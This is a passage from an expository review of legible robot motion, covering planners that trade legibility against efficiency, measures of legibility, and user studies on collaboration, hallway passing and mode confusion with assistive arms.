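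The robot can also do without any bonus for being understood. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, study a robot and a person who receive the same reward, where only the robot knows what type of robot it is. A "capable" robot can reach every block on a table, while a "confused" one can reach only the nearby blocks. In an assistance game, the person has the hidden information instead, but the value of informing the other side works in the same way. The planner treats the person's belief b as part of the situation and works out the value of each state s:

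V(s, b) = r(s) + max over actions of Σ b(θ) · V(next s, next b),

where r(s) is the immediate reward and b(θ) is the probability the person gives to the robot being type θ. A revealing action changes the next b. It is worth taking only if what the person then does better earns more than the action costs.

One of their examples shows how this can favor leaving the person uninformed about the robot. The team starts at 0.6 on a line, with a block worth 1 point at 0 and a block worth 2 points at 2. In each of five steps, the person can move the team by 0.2 and the robot can move it by 0.1. A capable robot can move the team in either direction, but a confused one can only move it left. The person believes there is a 20 percent chance that the robot is capable. The optimal policy for both types is to go left and take the certain point, so the person never learns which type the robot is.

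That result depends on how quickly the person learns. Someone who could identify the robot from its first move would do better to start by moving right. A capable robot would then be at 0.9 and could still reach the 2-point block, while a confused one would be at 0.7 with enough time to go back for the 1-point block. The average reward would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points instead of 1. In their simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that withholding information was optimal more often when people learned slowly or the interaction was short.

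They also compared this approach with a weighted sum by giving a second robot a bonus for informative actions. Thirty people shared control of a simulated car with each robot for three moves at a time, and 13 others built block towers with a real arm. In the tower task, people identified the robot's type correctly 75 percent of the time when it had the bonus and 48 percent of the time when it didn't, which is no better than guessing. Yet both groups earned more reward with the robot that had no bonus, and neither group clearly preferred one robot.

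These tasks favored the robot without a bonus. Sagheb and colleagues had confirmed beforehand that withholding information was optimal from the starting states they used. In the tower task, the team gained 0.5 points for picking the same block and lost 0.5 for picking different ones, while a taller block added only 0.1. Matching a consistent partner therefore mattered far more than knowing what that partner could reach. The studies show that a bonus for informing people can reduce the joint reward, but they don't show how often this happens.

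Without a legibility bonus, designers don't have to choose a weight for it, but the robot needs to know the reward, the person's initial belief and how the person learns, and it has to assume that the person acts rationally. If it overestimates how quickly the person learns, it will make moves to send signals that the person misses.

A robot can avoid modeling all this by learning from joint work with people. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch et al., 2017), a humanoid robot worked with 30 people and was rewarded for the efficiency of the joint task, and its motion became more legible. Grizou, a co-author, explains that a person who recognizes the robot's intention sooner can start the complementary action sooner, so rewarding speed indirectly rewards legibility. But the robot learns legibility only to the extent that the training task rewards it.

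### A break-even calculation

The value of a detour depends on how often the robot is wrong. Suppose a robot helps someone who controls it with a joystick, and a legible detour takes 1.2 seconds longer every time. When the robot is heading for the wrong object, the detour lets the person notice early and saves 6 seconds of backtracking. These figures are invented. If the robot is wrong with probability p, the average saving is

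6p − 1.2 seconds,

so on time alone the detour pays if the robot is wrong more than 20 percent of the time. This assumes that the person always catches the mistake. If they catch only half of the mistakes, the average saving per mistake is 3 seconds and the robot has to be wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

A detour can also help when the robot is right, because a person who sees that it has understood can stop steering. Suppose this spares them 2 seconds of steering, and they would accept 0.3 seconds of waiting to avoid each second of it. The effort saved is then worth 0.6 seconds, and the detour pays if

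6p + 0.6(1 − p) > 1.2,

which means the robot has to be wrong only about 11 percent of the time. If the saved effort were worth more than 1.2 seconds, the detour would pay even for a robot that was never wrong.

The robot can use its own belief to estimate p. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the most likely goal, its estimated chance of being wrong is 30 percent, and the detour saves time on average. At 0.9, the detour no longer saves time. But an overconfident robot will skip the detour precisely when the person most needs early warning of a mistake.

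### When legibility is worth little

If the goals are far apart, the efficient path already shows which one the robot has chosen, so exaggerating the motion is mostly wasteful. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues measured the lost efficiency in simulation, with a mobile robot driving to one of two well-separated goals. They scaled efficiency so that the least efficient training demonstration scored 0 and the most efficient 1. Legibility Diffuser, which exaggerates in every scene, averaged −0.07, slightly worse than the least efficient demonstration. A model that switches to efficient motion in clear scenes averaged 0.85.

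A detour also adds little if the person knows the order of the task. If a robot fetches cups for tea orders in a fixed sequence, the person preparing the tea already knows which cup comes next. Knowing the robot's choice early saves time when the robot chooses the order and the person has to get the ingredients that go with each cup.

Sometimes the person doesn't need to coordinate with the robot. When a robot restocks a shelf across the room, nobody needs to know early which box it will pick up, and a predictable path is more efficient and less distracting than a legible one.

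### Setting the balance automatically

Some recent planners adjust the balance to the scene. The switch that Jacquet Crétides and colleagues built in 2026 rests on a formal definition of ambiguity. A scene is ambiguous if, on the efficient path, there is another object for which

P(true goal) − P(other object) < τ,

where τ is a chosen threshold. In the example with objects at (3, 10) and (−3, 10), the straight path gave probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26 after two fifths of the way, a difference of 0.48. A threshold of 0.5 would make the robot move legibly at that point, and a threshold of 0.4 would not. Someone therefore still has to choose a number, although a difference in probability is easier to interpret than a cost limit. The robot approximates this test with its ellipse around the path, which takes into account where the objects are but not whether the person is watching or needs the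 information.

The planner by Amirian and colleagues changes the balance between legibility and efficiency along the route. It weights the similarity terms by the robot's distance from its target divided by its distance from the other person, so legibility counts for less as the robot approaches its target. In the diffusion method by Shi and colleagues, by contrast, whoever sets the dial chooses the balance.

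How much efficiency a robot gives up should also depend on how closely the person is watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* uses an observer model that divides every cost by a number λ (not the trust-region λ), which grows with distraction. If doubling λ halves the evidence a pedestrian takes from the robot's motion, a probability of 0.88 drops to 0.73. A planner might then swing wider for someone who is slightly distracted. If the person isn't watching at all, no swing changes the probability, so a planner using a weighted sum would choose the efficient path. The researchers leave it to future work to build a robot that estimates λ from its surroundings and adjusts its motion.

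## How is legibility measured?

Researchers measure legibility either by calculating it from an observer model or by showing people the robot's motion and recording how they respond. A planner needs a numerical measure of legibility to balance it against efficiency.

### The measures and what they miss

The legibility score is the easiest measure to use. It needs only a trajectory, the candidate goals and a cost function, so a researcher can score thousands of movements without recruiting anyone. But it doesn't account for factors missing from the observer model, usually including the angle from which the person sees the arm.

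*Legible Shared Autonomy* scores an action by taking the logarithm of the probability that a user heading for the inferred goal would choose it, then subtracting the same logarithm for the most easily confused alternative goal. If the inferred goal is the bottle and the probabilities are 0.3 for the bottle, 0.1 for the cup and 0.02 for the plate, the score is log(0.3/0.1) = 1.1. The score would stay at 1.1 if the plate's probability rose to 0.1, even though the observer would then have two plausible wrong objects to rule out.

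Researchers often measure legibility by showing people a video of the robot moving and asking them to stop it as soon as they know the robot's goal. They record when each viewer stops the video and which goal the viewer names. The stopping time also depends on how cautious viewers are and how fast they press the button, so Dragan and Srinivasa slowed their videos down to make reaction time matter less. A viewer who stops early also provides no information about the rest of the movement.

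Researchers often combine how early a viewer guesses the robot's goal and whether the guess is right into one score, with zero for a wrong guess and more points for an earlier correct one. This can hide important differences. On a scale from 0 to 10, a movement that everyone reads correctly at the halfway point averages 5, and so does one that half the viewers read correctly at once and the other half get wrong. The second movement is much worse for someone working next to the arm because it misleads half its viewers.

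Scoring a wrong guess as zero also assumes that the viewer would never correct it, though everyone knows the goal once the hand arrives. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the probability of a correct guess at every moment. With two goals, they set this probability to 0.5 at the start of the video and 1 at the end, then drew straight lines from both points to each viewer's answer. If a viewer guesses wrong 30 percent of the way through, the probability is 0 at that moment and then rises steadily to 1. The straight lines are an assumption, but they are more realistic than assuming that the viewer never corrects a wrong guess.

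A researcher can also cut the video at a fixed moment, instead of letting viewers choose when to stop, and ask them to predict the robot's goal and rate their confidence. The rating helps distinguish viewers who know from those who are guessing. However, the result applies only to that moment, and a movement that is clear halfway through may have been misleading earlier. Viewers who must choose between two objects also can't report that they think the robot is going for neither, unless the researcher asks.

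Questionnaires ask people how well they understood the robot. *SHRIMP* (2026), a paper on refining robot task plans, reproduces items from the Transparency Of Robots Scale, such as "It is clear to me what the robot does" and "The robot's behavior is predictable," which people rate from 1 to 7. These items measure a general impression, so they can't show when someone recognized the goal of a particular movement. The word "predictable" is also a problem, because people tend to call a robot's motion predictable when the motion helps them.

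Finally, researchers can give people a task and watch what they do. A useful measure is coordination time, the time from the start of the robot's motion until the person infers the right goal. If the person's job is to take whichever object the robot leaves, the moment they start reaching for the correct one gives an upper limit on this time, because they may have understood earlier and waited.

Other studies measure behavior that legibility should affect. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines how people correct a robot they are supervising, and *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* measures pedestrians' acceleration and path regularity alongside a survey. These measures are closer to what matters in practice but harder to interpret. For example, a pedestrian may walk smoothly because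 they recognized the robot's intent early or because they stayed far away from it.

### The 432-person experiment

Dragan and colleagues used several of these measures in an online experiment with 432 people. They tested whether people would find the movement with the higher computed legibility score more legible, and whether the one with the higher computed predictability score would better match what people expected.

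The researchers filmed or simulated a point on a screen, the robot HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Each character made one predictable and one legible movement. For HERB, the timing, elbow position and finger motion were the same in both videos, so that only the path would differ. The researchers cropped out the human's head so that viewers couldn't infer the goal from the person's gaze.

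One group of participants judged predictability. They knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well each of the character's two movements matched it. The other group judged legibility. Each person watched one movement and stopped the video when they knew the goal. They saw only one movement because the goal was the same in every video, so they would already have known it in a second.

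Legible movements scored 6.75 on the combined measure of speed and correctness, compared with 5.73 for predictable movements (p = 0.019). Guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5, which is consistent with a scale from 0 to 10. On that scale, if everyone had guessed correctly, the difference would mean viewers of the legible movement recognized the goal about a tenth of the video sooner. The effect was small, as the choice of movement accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

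The advantage of legible movement looked weaker for the human than for the point or HERB. People who watched the human's legible movement usually guessed correctly but took longer to answer. However, the difference between the characters was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

The predictability results were less consistent. Averaged over all three characters, people rated the predictable movement 0.8 points closer to what they had expected, again a small effect. Dragan and Srinivasa report that this held for the point and the human, but they give an adjusted p-value of 0.28 for the human, which would not be significant. Either the number is a misprint or the claim is too strong. Most people did draw a straight path for both characters, which supports the claim.

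For HERB, the computed predictability was 0.54 for the direct path and 0.42 for the legible one, but people thought the legible path matched their expectations at least as well. Some had drawn straight lines, and others something close to the legible swing. To understand this result, the researchers questioned the five people described earlier. One expected HERB to grasp the bottle from above, and another expected it to push against the other object for support. The observer model assumed a cost function that these people didn't share.

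### When a planner is graded by its own observer model

If researchers evaluate a planner with the same legibility score it was designed to maximize, it will score well whether or not people find its movements legible. In the earlier example with two objects on a table, the detour raised the score from 0.70 to 0.78. Both numbers come from the formula alone and would be the same even if people didn't infer goals the way the formula assumes.

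One of the two measures Shi and colleagues used to evaluate their model was the same kind of score they had used to label the training movements, weighted differently over time. This score improved steadily as they adjusted the model's setting from ambiguous to legible. The improvement shows that the model had learned to follow its labels, but not that people would notice the difference. Shi and colleagues plan to involve human participants in future work.

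Their other measure, distance from the wrong object, avoids evaluating the model only by its own score, but it doesn't include the right object. Suppose the objects are at (3, 10) and (−3, 10) and the hand backs away from (0, 0) to (0, −5). Its distance from the wrong object grows from 10.4 to 15.3, so the measure improves. But the hand is still equally far from both objects, and an observer has learned nothing about which one the robot is reaching for.

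*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes learning what people expect from people themselves. Researchers would ask people to demonstrate the motion they would choose for a known goal, or to endorse one, and fit a probability distribution to these examples. They would then calculate a robot's predictability as

(1/N) · log P(whole motion | goal, context),

where N is the number of time steps. Dividing by N keeps long movements from scoring lower just because they have more steps. People's interventions could refine the distribution by lowering the probability of motions they tend to interrupt.

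The proposal treats such scores as substitutes for human judgment and recommends that researchers check them with new participants and in new conditions. This would catch a model that only fits the people it was trained on. For legibility, the proposal recommends reporting the set of possible goals, how much of the motion people saw and how long they took to infer the right goal. The number of possible goals matters because 50 percent correct is no better than chance with two objects but twice as good as chance with four.

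### Comparing frameworks on independent movements

Most papers on legible motion test their method by generating one movement with it and another with a baseline method, then asking people to guess the goals. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) point out in *A new approach to evaluating legibility* that comparing ten methods this way would take 45 experiments. The comparison would also test each method on very few movements.

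They instead made a fixed set of movements by hand, without using any of the methods, and asked people to guess the goals. They then used each method's scoring formula to rate the same movements and calculated how closely each formula's ranking matched the ranking based on people's guesses. Anyone with a new formula can reuse the guesses, so further comparisons take little work.

In the main test, a real robot arm made eight movements, each toward one of three objects. Wallkötter and colleagues cut each video at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the movement, giving 32 clips. They recruited 640 people online, about 80 for each movement. A clip's legibility was the share of viewers who named the right object. One movement was deliberately confusing, and most people got it wrong at first.

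The ten formulas came from six papers, and most of their correlations with people's guesses were around 0.5 in size, where 1 would be a perfect match. The formula by Busch and colleagues had the strongest correlation, but it includes people's guesses, so using it takes as much work as asking them. Of the formulas that need no human input, Wallkötter and colleagues recommend one by Bodden and colleagues, which compares the direction of the hand's motion with the direction of the goal. Dragan's legibility score did about as well as most of the others. A formula by Zhao and colleagues had the weakest correlation.

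All the formulas designed as rewards for reinforcement learning correlated negatively with how well people understood the clips. Wallkötter and colleagues attribute this to the formulas' penalty for long paths. Clips that show more of the movement make the goal clearer but also contain a longer path, so the formulas penalize them more.

The same feature of the test probably makes some of the other formulas look better than they are. People generally guessed better as they saw more of the movement, so even a formula that only recorded how far the arm had traveled would correlate with their guesses. Comparing clips cut at the same point would test more directly whether a formula can distinguish clear movements from unclear ones. Wallkötter and colleagues also used the settings from the original papers without tuning them, which may have put some formulas at a disadvantage.

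Most of the formulas correlated strongly with one another (above 0.5). Dragan's score had only low or medium correlations with the others, perhaps because many later methods were designed to differ from it. These figures are absolute values, so two formulas that rank the clips in opposite orders also count as agreeing. A strong correlation also doesn't show that either formula is accurate, since both could share the same mistake.

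A smaller test with 102 people showed one such mistake, in which Dragan's score rated the straighter of two simulated movements as more legible. Viewers watched the first half of the movements from one of three angles, and the angle changed how often they guessed correctly. Only two of the ten formulas account for the angle: the one that uses people's guesses and a version of Dragan's score by Nikolaidis and colleagues, which projects the motion onto the viewer's field of view. With only two movements, the test is weak evidence of how the formulas rank in general.

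Tests on independent movements avoid grading a planner only on its own output, but they leave out the movements the planner would choose. A formula may rank ordinary movements well and still give a high score to an extreme swing that confuses people. In the trust-region experiment, for example, the computed score kept rising after people's guesses had stopped improving. A new planner therefore needs tests on both independent movements and its own.

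### Watching a video and standing beside a robot

Online viewers have advantages that a person working beside the robot lacks. They see the movement from the start, from an angle the researcher has chosen, and have nothing else to do. They also know which goals are possible. Someone chopping vegetables may look up when the arm is already halfway to the bottle, and may not have thought of the bottle as a possible goal.

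Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested the same robot messages online and in person. A wheeled robot signaled, for example, that it was about to turn or that something had gone wrong, using either a strip of lights or a small humanoid mounted on top, which spoke and gestured. The 97 people who watched videos chose the right meaning 65 percent of the time on average, compared with 35 percent for the 139 visitors who saw the robot in a Munich museum. Accuracy fell more for the lights than for the speech and gestures.

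The size of this drop is uncertain. The online viewers and the visitors were different people, and the online viewers could replay the videos, whereas the visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30. The averages are also hard to reconcile with the results for individual messages. Across both settings, people correctly understood the humanoid's request for attention 85 percent of the time, its error message 91 percent and its turn signal 77 percent, yet its overall average was only 55 percent. The study tested lights, speech and gestures rather than reaching movements, and the visitors watched the robot without working with it.

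### When ratings and behavior disagree

People can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item questionnaire that measures this feeling, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They also asked 200 people to predict how a program would classify the sentiment of sentences. The correlation between people's ratings and the accuracy of their predictions was only 0.05.

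When Schuff and colleagues made the program more random, people predicted it less accurately but rated it as no less predictable. Presenting an explanation as a heatmap instead of a bar chart raised the ratings without improving the predictions. Still, higher ratings went with somewhat more accurate predictions once the analysis accounted for trust, time taken and other factors.

The study used a text classifier, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for robots. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of the sentences and so overestimated how well they understood the program. People watching a robot arm could make a similar mistake, because they know how they would reach for the bottle themselves.

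People can also act more trustingly than their ratings suggest. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* cites a study in which people carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy. The paper therefore recommends recording how often people intervene, override the robot or pull away over repeated sessions, because novelty effects fade over weeks. It also recommends reporting rare events, since one unexplained lunge may matter more than many ordinary trials.

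## Does legible motion help people work alongside a robot?

Legible motion helps most when the robot's ordinary motion leaves its goal unclear and a person can't start their part of the task until they know that goal. In other situations, researchers have found smaller benefits, no benefit or occasionally a disadvantage.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed mobile robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four colored cups, and the person gathered the ingredients that went with that color. People knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they had to work out its choice only for the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, while the back cups stood close together and farther from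 the robot, so the third order was the main test of whether people could infer the robot's choice from its motion.

Each person filled the four orders three times, once each with functional, predictable and legible motion. On the third order, coordination time was 33 percent lower with legible than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster. Functional motion was much worse than either. On the first order, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, because the direct path already showed which cup the robot was reaching for. One participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order every time, and he recognized the third cup almost at once even though the robot was moving functionally in that round.

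The total time for the third order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). Video showed that some people identified the cup earlier but then looked back at the robot to check, which slowed them down. Legible motion probably still saved some time, since 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with it, and a sign test on that count gives p = 0.008. The reported degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated the 54 measurements as coming from 54 different people, which makes it harder to detect a small but consistent difference within each person.

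Two features of the design affect how far these results apply. All the motions took the same time, so the robot moved faster along the longer legible path and the detour added no delay. A robot already moving at its speed limit couldn't do this and would arrive later. The functional motion was also unusually hard to read. The functional planner produces a different path each time, so Dragan and colleagues generated several and chose the one with the lowest legibility score. The study therefore shows how much functional motion can disrupt teamwork, but not how much it usually does.

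Twelve of the 18 people preferred the legible motion. They rated functional motion lowest on qualities such as fluency and trust, while the small differences between legible and predictable motion were not significant. They felt equally safe with both. Some leaned away from the arm when it moved functionally, but most kept working beside it. They complained mainly that it was hard to coordinate with. Some thought the robot was searching for a cup or trying to trick them.

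The button-pressing task in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* depended on the robot's goal in the same way. As Grizou describes it, the robot reached for a colored button, and the person had to press a button of the same color as soon as they felt sure of the robot's target. Experiments like these tend to use ambiguous scenes because a clear scene would leave no benefit to measure. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, for example, the two boxes on the table were only 8 cm apart. The average benefit would be smaller over a working day, when many reaches are easy to predict.

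### Why people called the legible motion predictable

Dragan and colleagues expected people to rate the predictable motion as more predictable, but people tended to rate the legible motion slightly higher. They did so even though the questions were clearly about the path to a cup that they already knew was the robot's target. The practice round had also used predictable motion, which should have made people expect it. Some described the legible motion as natural or direct and the predictable motion as inefficient. Some incorrectly said that the predictable motion had started toward the other cup.

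Dragan and colleagues call this rationalization, meaning that people come to believe they would have expected the motion that made their task easier. As evidence, they cite a correlation of 0.91 between people's ratings of legibility and predictability. Part of this probably comes from the functional motion, which people rated low on both scales, so the two ratings would correlate even if people had clearly distinguished legible from predictable motion. The order of the ratings is better evidence for rationalization, although the difference between the two motions was not significant.

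In an online follow-up, 16 people watched a motion from the practice round, imagined how the robot would move in the test, and then chose which of two videos better matched what they had imagined. They didn't have to infer the robot's goal or do anything in response. They chose the predictable motion about 70 percent of the time (p = 0.0251). A one-sided test gives exactly this p-value for 22 out of 32 choices, so each person probably chose twice. Since two choices by one person are not fully independent, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

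If people rationalize this way, a legible detour may seem less odd to someone working with the robot than to someone only watching it. The cost function would then overestimate how much the detour bothers a collaborator.

### Taking an object from a robot

A robot can also give people the information they need earlier without taking a longer path. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025), people in virtual reality used a magnetic grabber to take a peg from a robot arm, and had to match the peg's angle to within 10 degrees. In one experiment, the robot turned the peg to its final angle before moving forward, during the first half of the movement, during the second half, or gradually throughout. The forward movement was the same each time. People performed better when they could see the required angle earlier.

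Another experiment compared four speed profiles. Smooth acceleration and deceleration improved people's performance, and most of the benefit seemed to come from how the robot slowed down just before the person took the peg. In this case the robot's goal mattered less than whether the peg was moving slowly enough to catch.

Keenan and Dessing also compared a robot that started moving first with one that waited for the person. When the robot went first, people started sooner and made shorter, straighter movements. Some of this advantage may come from the robot's head start, since the peg would be closer to its final position by the time the person reached for it.

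Twenty-four people took part in the experiment on who moved first. A group of 24, including four of the same people, took part in the other two experiments. Keenan and Dessing excluded five people from those two experiments because they missed more than half of the pegs. They describe the research as exploratory. The pegs were also virtual, so they had no weight and couldn't pinch participants' fingers.

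### Novices working close to an arm

Legible motion made no measurable difference to comfort in *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023). Forty students who had never worked with a physical robot screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm took blocks from the same table. They did this 12 times and rated their comfort from 0 to 10 after each round.

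The researchers varied the arm's speed, whether its motion was legible, and how much its workspace overlapped with the person's. People were significantly more comfortable when the arm stayed out of the area where their hands moved (p = 0.0001). Neither legibility (p = 0.57) nor speed (p = 0.99) had a significant effect.

The task gave people little reason to care which block the arm would take. A screen told them which bolt to work on, and they only had to put a new block in the empty place afterward. The legible motion may also not have made the target very clear. The arm first lined up with the target's column in a grid of blocks and bolts, then moved along that column. In the predictable motion, it went straight to the block. Howell and colleagues believed that people would use the grid to infer the target, but they didn't test whether people recognized it sooner.

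Howell and colleagues did find an effect on behavior. When the arm moved legibly, people paused more during the early rounds if it moved at about 10 cm per second than if it moved about twice as fast. When the arm went straight to the block, speed made little difference. They suspect that the slow legible motion confused people, who stopped to work out what the arm was doing. An arm at half speed also takes twice as long to line up with a column, so people get the information later. Each combination of speed and legibility had only ten participants, so this finding needs a larger test.

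### Clutter and straight paths

Most of the studies so far used only a few possible targets. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch a Baxter, a two-armed humanoid robot, reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 crowded together. The robot paused partway through each movement, and people ranked the objects they thought it might be reaching for.

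The researchers compared two legible planners. One, based on work by Bodden and colleagues, keeps the hand high until it is above the target and then lowers it. The other, which Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues designed, treats the target as attracting the hand and the other objects as repelling it. Objects close to the straight path repel the hand more strongly.

With both planners, people's first guesses were farther from the target on the crowded table than with the row of objects (p < 0.0001). Some of this difference is unavoidable because the crowded table had four times as many objects to choose from. The two planners performed about equally well with the row, but the new planner led to better guesses on the crowded table, especially early in the movement. A planner that does well on a tidy table may therefore do worse than another on a crowded one.

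A crowded table makes exaggeration harder because swinging away from one object often brings the hand closer to another. Many people watching Baxter asked for smoother movements without sharp turns, and many suggested straight lines. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues didn't test a straight-line planner, so they can't say whether legible planning works better in clutter than moving directly to the target. Their participants also only watched and guessed, so the study doesn't show whether clutter would slow shared work.

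Straight paths also did well in an earlier study that Kebüde and colleagues describe, where they showed a robot's intent better than curved ones like those Dragan and colleagues call legible. Kebüde and colleagues also describe a comparison by Bodden and colleagues in which simple or straight motions could be as clear as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. These results don't necessarily contradict the tea-order study. An arm's most efficient motion, which turns its joints as little as possible, often moves the hand along an arc. If an observer expects the hand to move in a straight line, straightening that arc can make the goal clearer without any exaggeration.

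### Passing a robot in a hallway

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* reports two experiments in which people passed a robot in a hallway. In the first, 45 people walked back and forth along a laboratory hallway 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long, putting stickers on a pad at each end. A slim wheeled robot always came from the opposite direction. Each person did five trials of six crossings, with a different algorithm in each trial:

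- The "no legibility" robot headed for its end of the hallway and avoided collisions.
- The "destination" robot also earned a reward for making clear which end it was heading for.
- The "fixed side" robot signaled a passing side that the researchers had chosen at random.
- The "adaptive side" robot predicted which side the person would take and signaled the other.
- The "Social Momentum" robot strengthened whichever passing side was already emerging.

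Social Momentum, which Mavrogiannis and colleagues developed earlier, uses the fact that two walkers rotate around each other as they pass, clockwise if they pass on one side and counterclockwise if they pass on the other. The strength of the rotation shows how clearly they have settled on a side.

The table shows four of the results. The first column gives how long before their closest point the person and the robot had settled on a safe pass, meaning that their centers would stay at least 0.8 meters apart if both kept their speed and direction. The second gives the robot's share of the avoidance. People rated competence and discomfort on nine-point scales.

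| Algorithm | Safe pass settled (seconds before closest point) | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People's average acceleration was also significantly lower with the three robots that signaled a side than with either of the other two. How much people turned as they walked did not differ significantly among the robots. People rated Social Momentum and the adaptive robot as more competent than the rest.

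Making the destination clear didn't help people settle how to pass the robot any sooner. It may even have done harm, since the clearest way for the robot to show that it was heading for the other end was to drive straight down the middle, toward the person. Participants complained that this robot ignored where they were. The five robots did not differ significantly when participants were asked whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going, but the destination was never in doubt.

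Following the local custom can't fully explain why the robots that signaled a side did better. The person and the robot passed on the customary side in 69 percent of all encounters. With the fixed-side robot, the figure was only 51 percent, because the researchers had chosen its side at random. People still settled the pass earlier with this robot than with the two that didn't signal.

It is harder to tell whether people understood these robots better or just had more room. A robot that steers to one side early also frees the rest of the hallway, which increases the predicted distance between robot and person even if the person keeps walking straight. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. After the experiment, they also added the measure of when the pass was settled, so findings based on it need confirmation in a study designed around it.

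### People who aren't paying full attention

In the second hallway experiment, another 45 people walked the same route while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The researchers tested only Social Momentum, the adaptive robot and the robot with no legibility term. For comparison, they reused the results from the first experiment, in which people had not been distracted.

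When distracted, people reported about twice as much mental demand (8.6 versus 4.1 on a 21-point scale) and walked more slowly (0.96 versus 1.11 meters per second). But 91 percent of them answered every question correctly, so the listening task may have been easier than a real phone conversation.

Distracted people rated the three robots about equally but behaved differently around them. They settled how they would pass the robot 2.35 seconds before the closest point with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive robot and 0.81 seconds with the robot without a legibility term. They also accelerated significantly less with Social Momentum than with the robot without a legibility term. The adaptive robot reduced acceleration too, but not significantly.

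The researchers predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but the experiments did not show that distraction either increased or reduced the benefit. A direct test found no significant difference between the two groups in the effect of the algorithms on any measure, including the ratings, so the ratings don't establish that distracted people stopped noticing which robot was better. The two groups also took part in separate experiments with different numbers of trials, so distraction was not the only difference between them.

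Walking speed may also matter. Among distracted people, Social Momentum reduced acceleration by 0.12 meters per second squared at a slower walking pace and by 0.25 at a faster one. Among attentive people, the reduction was significant only at the faster pace (0.17). These results fit the idea that early information helps more when people have less time to react, although the overall test of whether the benefit depended on walking speed was not significant. The robot never moved faster than 0.33 meters per second, about a third of normal walking speed in the experiment, so people had much longer to read its motion than they would with a robot moving at their speed.

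## Why do people lose track of what an assistive robot is doing?

People lose track of an automated system when it changes state without their noticing. They then act as if it were still in the old state, and the result surprises them. Researchers have studied this closely in airliner cockpits. With an assistive robot, the state that changes may be its estimate of what the person wants.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

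A mode is a setting that determines what a system does with a given input. With caps lock on, for example, the same key types a capital letter instead of a lowercase one. Mode confusion occurs when a person is mistaken about which state or goal an automated system is acting on. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) argued that every added mode gives people more to do, because they have to track which mode is active and what the automation is doing in it.

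Unlike caps lock, which changes only when someone presses the key, cockpit automation can also change modes because of its internal logic, its sensors or the way it interprets a pilot's input. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) use the term "automation surprise" for cases where the automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they did. Crews generally discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behavior rather than from the displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

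Woods and Sarter found that people are most likely to lose track of what automation is doing when it acts without a command immediately beforehand, they have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Mode confusion was one of several causes of the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which was landing at San Francisco in 2013. The Los Angeles Times, in *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014), reported that the pilots had switched off only part of the automated flight system during the approach. This put the automatic throttle into a hold mode, so it didn't respond when the airspeed dropped. The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, listed the unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control as part of the probable cause, along with the crew's mismanaged descent, poor monitoring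 of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing.

### Switching modes on a robot arm

Assistive arms have modes because they can move in more ways than a joystick can. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, studied the JACO, a wheelchair-mounted arm. Its user controls seven things (three directions of movement, three rotations and the gripper) with a three-axis joystick. The arm therefore needs at least three modes: one for moving the hand, one for turning the wrist and one for the fingers. With a two-axis joystick it needs four, as in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (2025).

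Pushing the same joystick forward might move the robot's hand, turn its wrist or drive the wheelchair, depending on the mode. Someone who tries to bring a glass of water closer while the arm is still in wrist mode may spill it.

Herlant and colleagues interviewed three people who used a JACO robot arm at home every day. The users said that even eating took too many movements, and they often gave up such tasks and relied on their caregivers. They also found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, although a pattern of four lights showed it.

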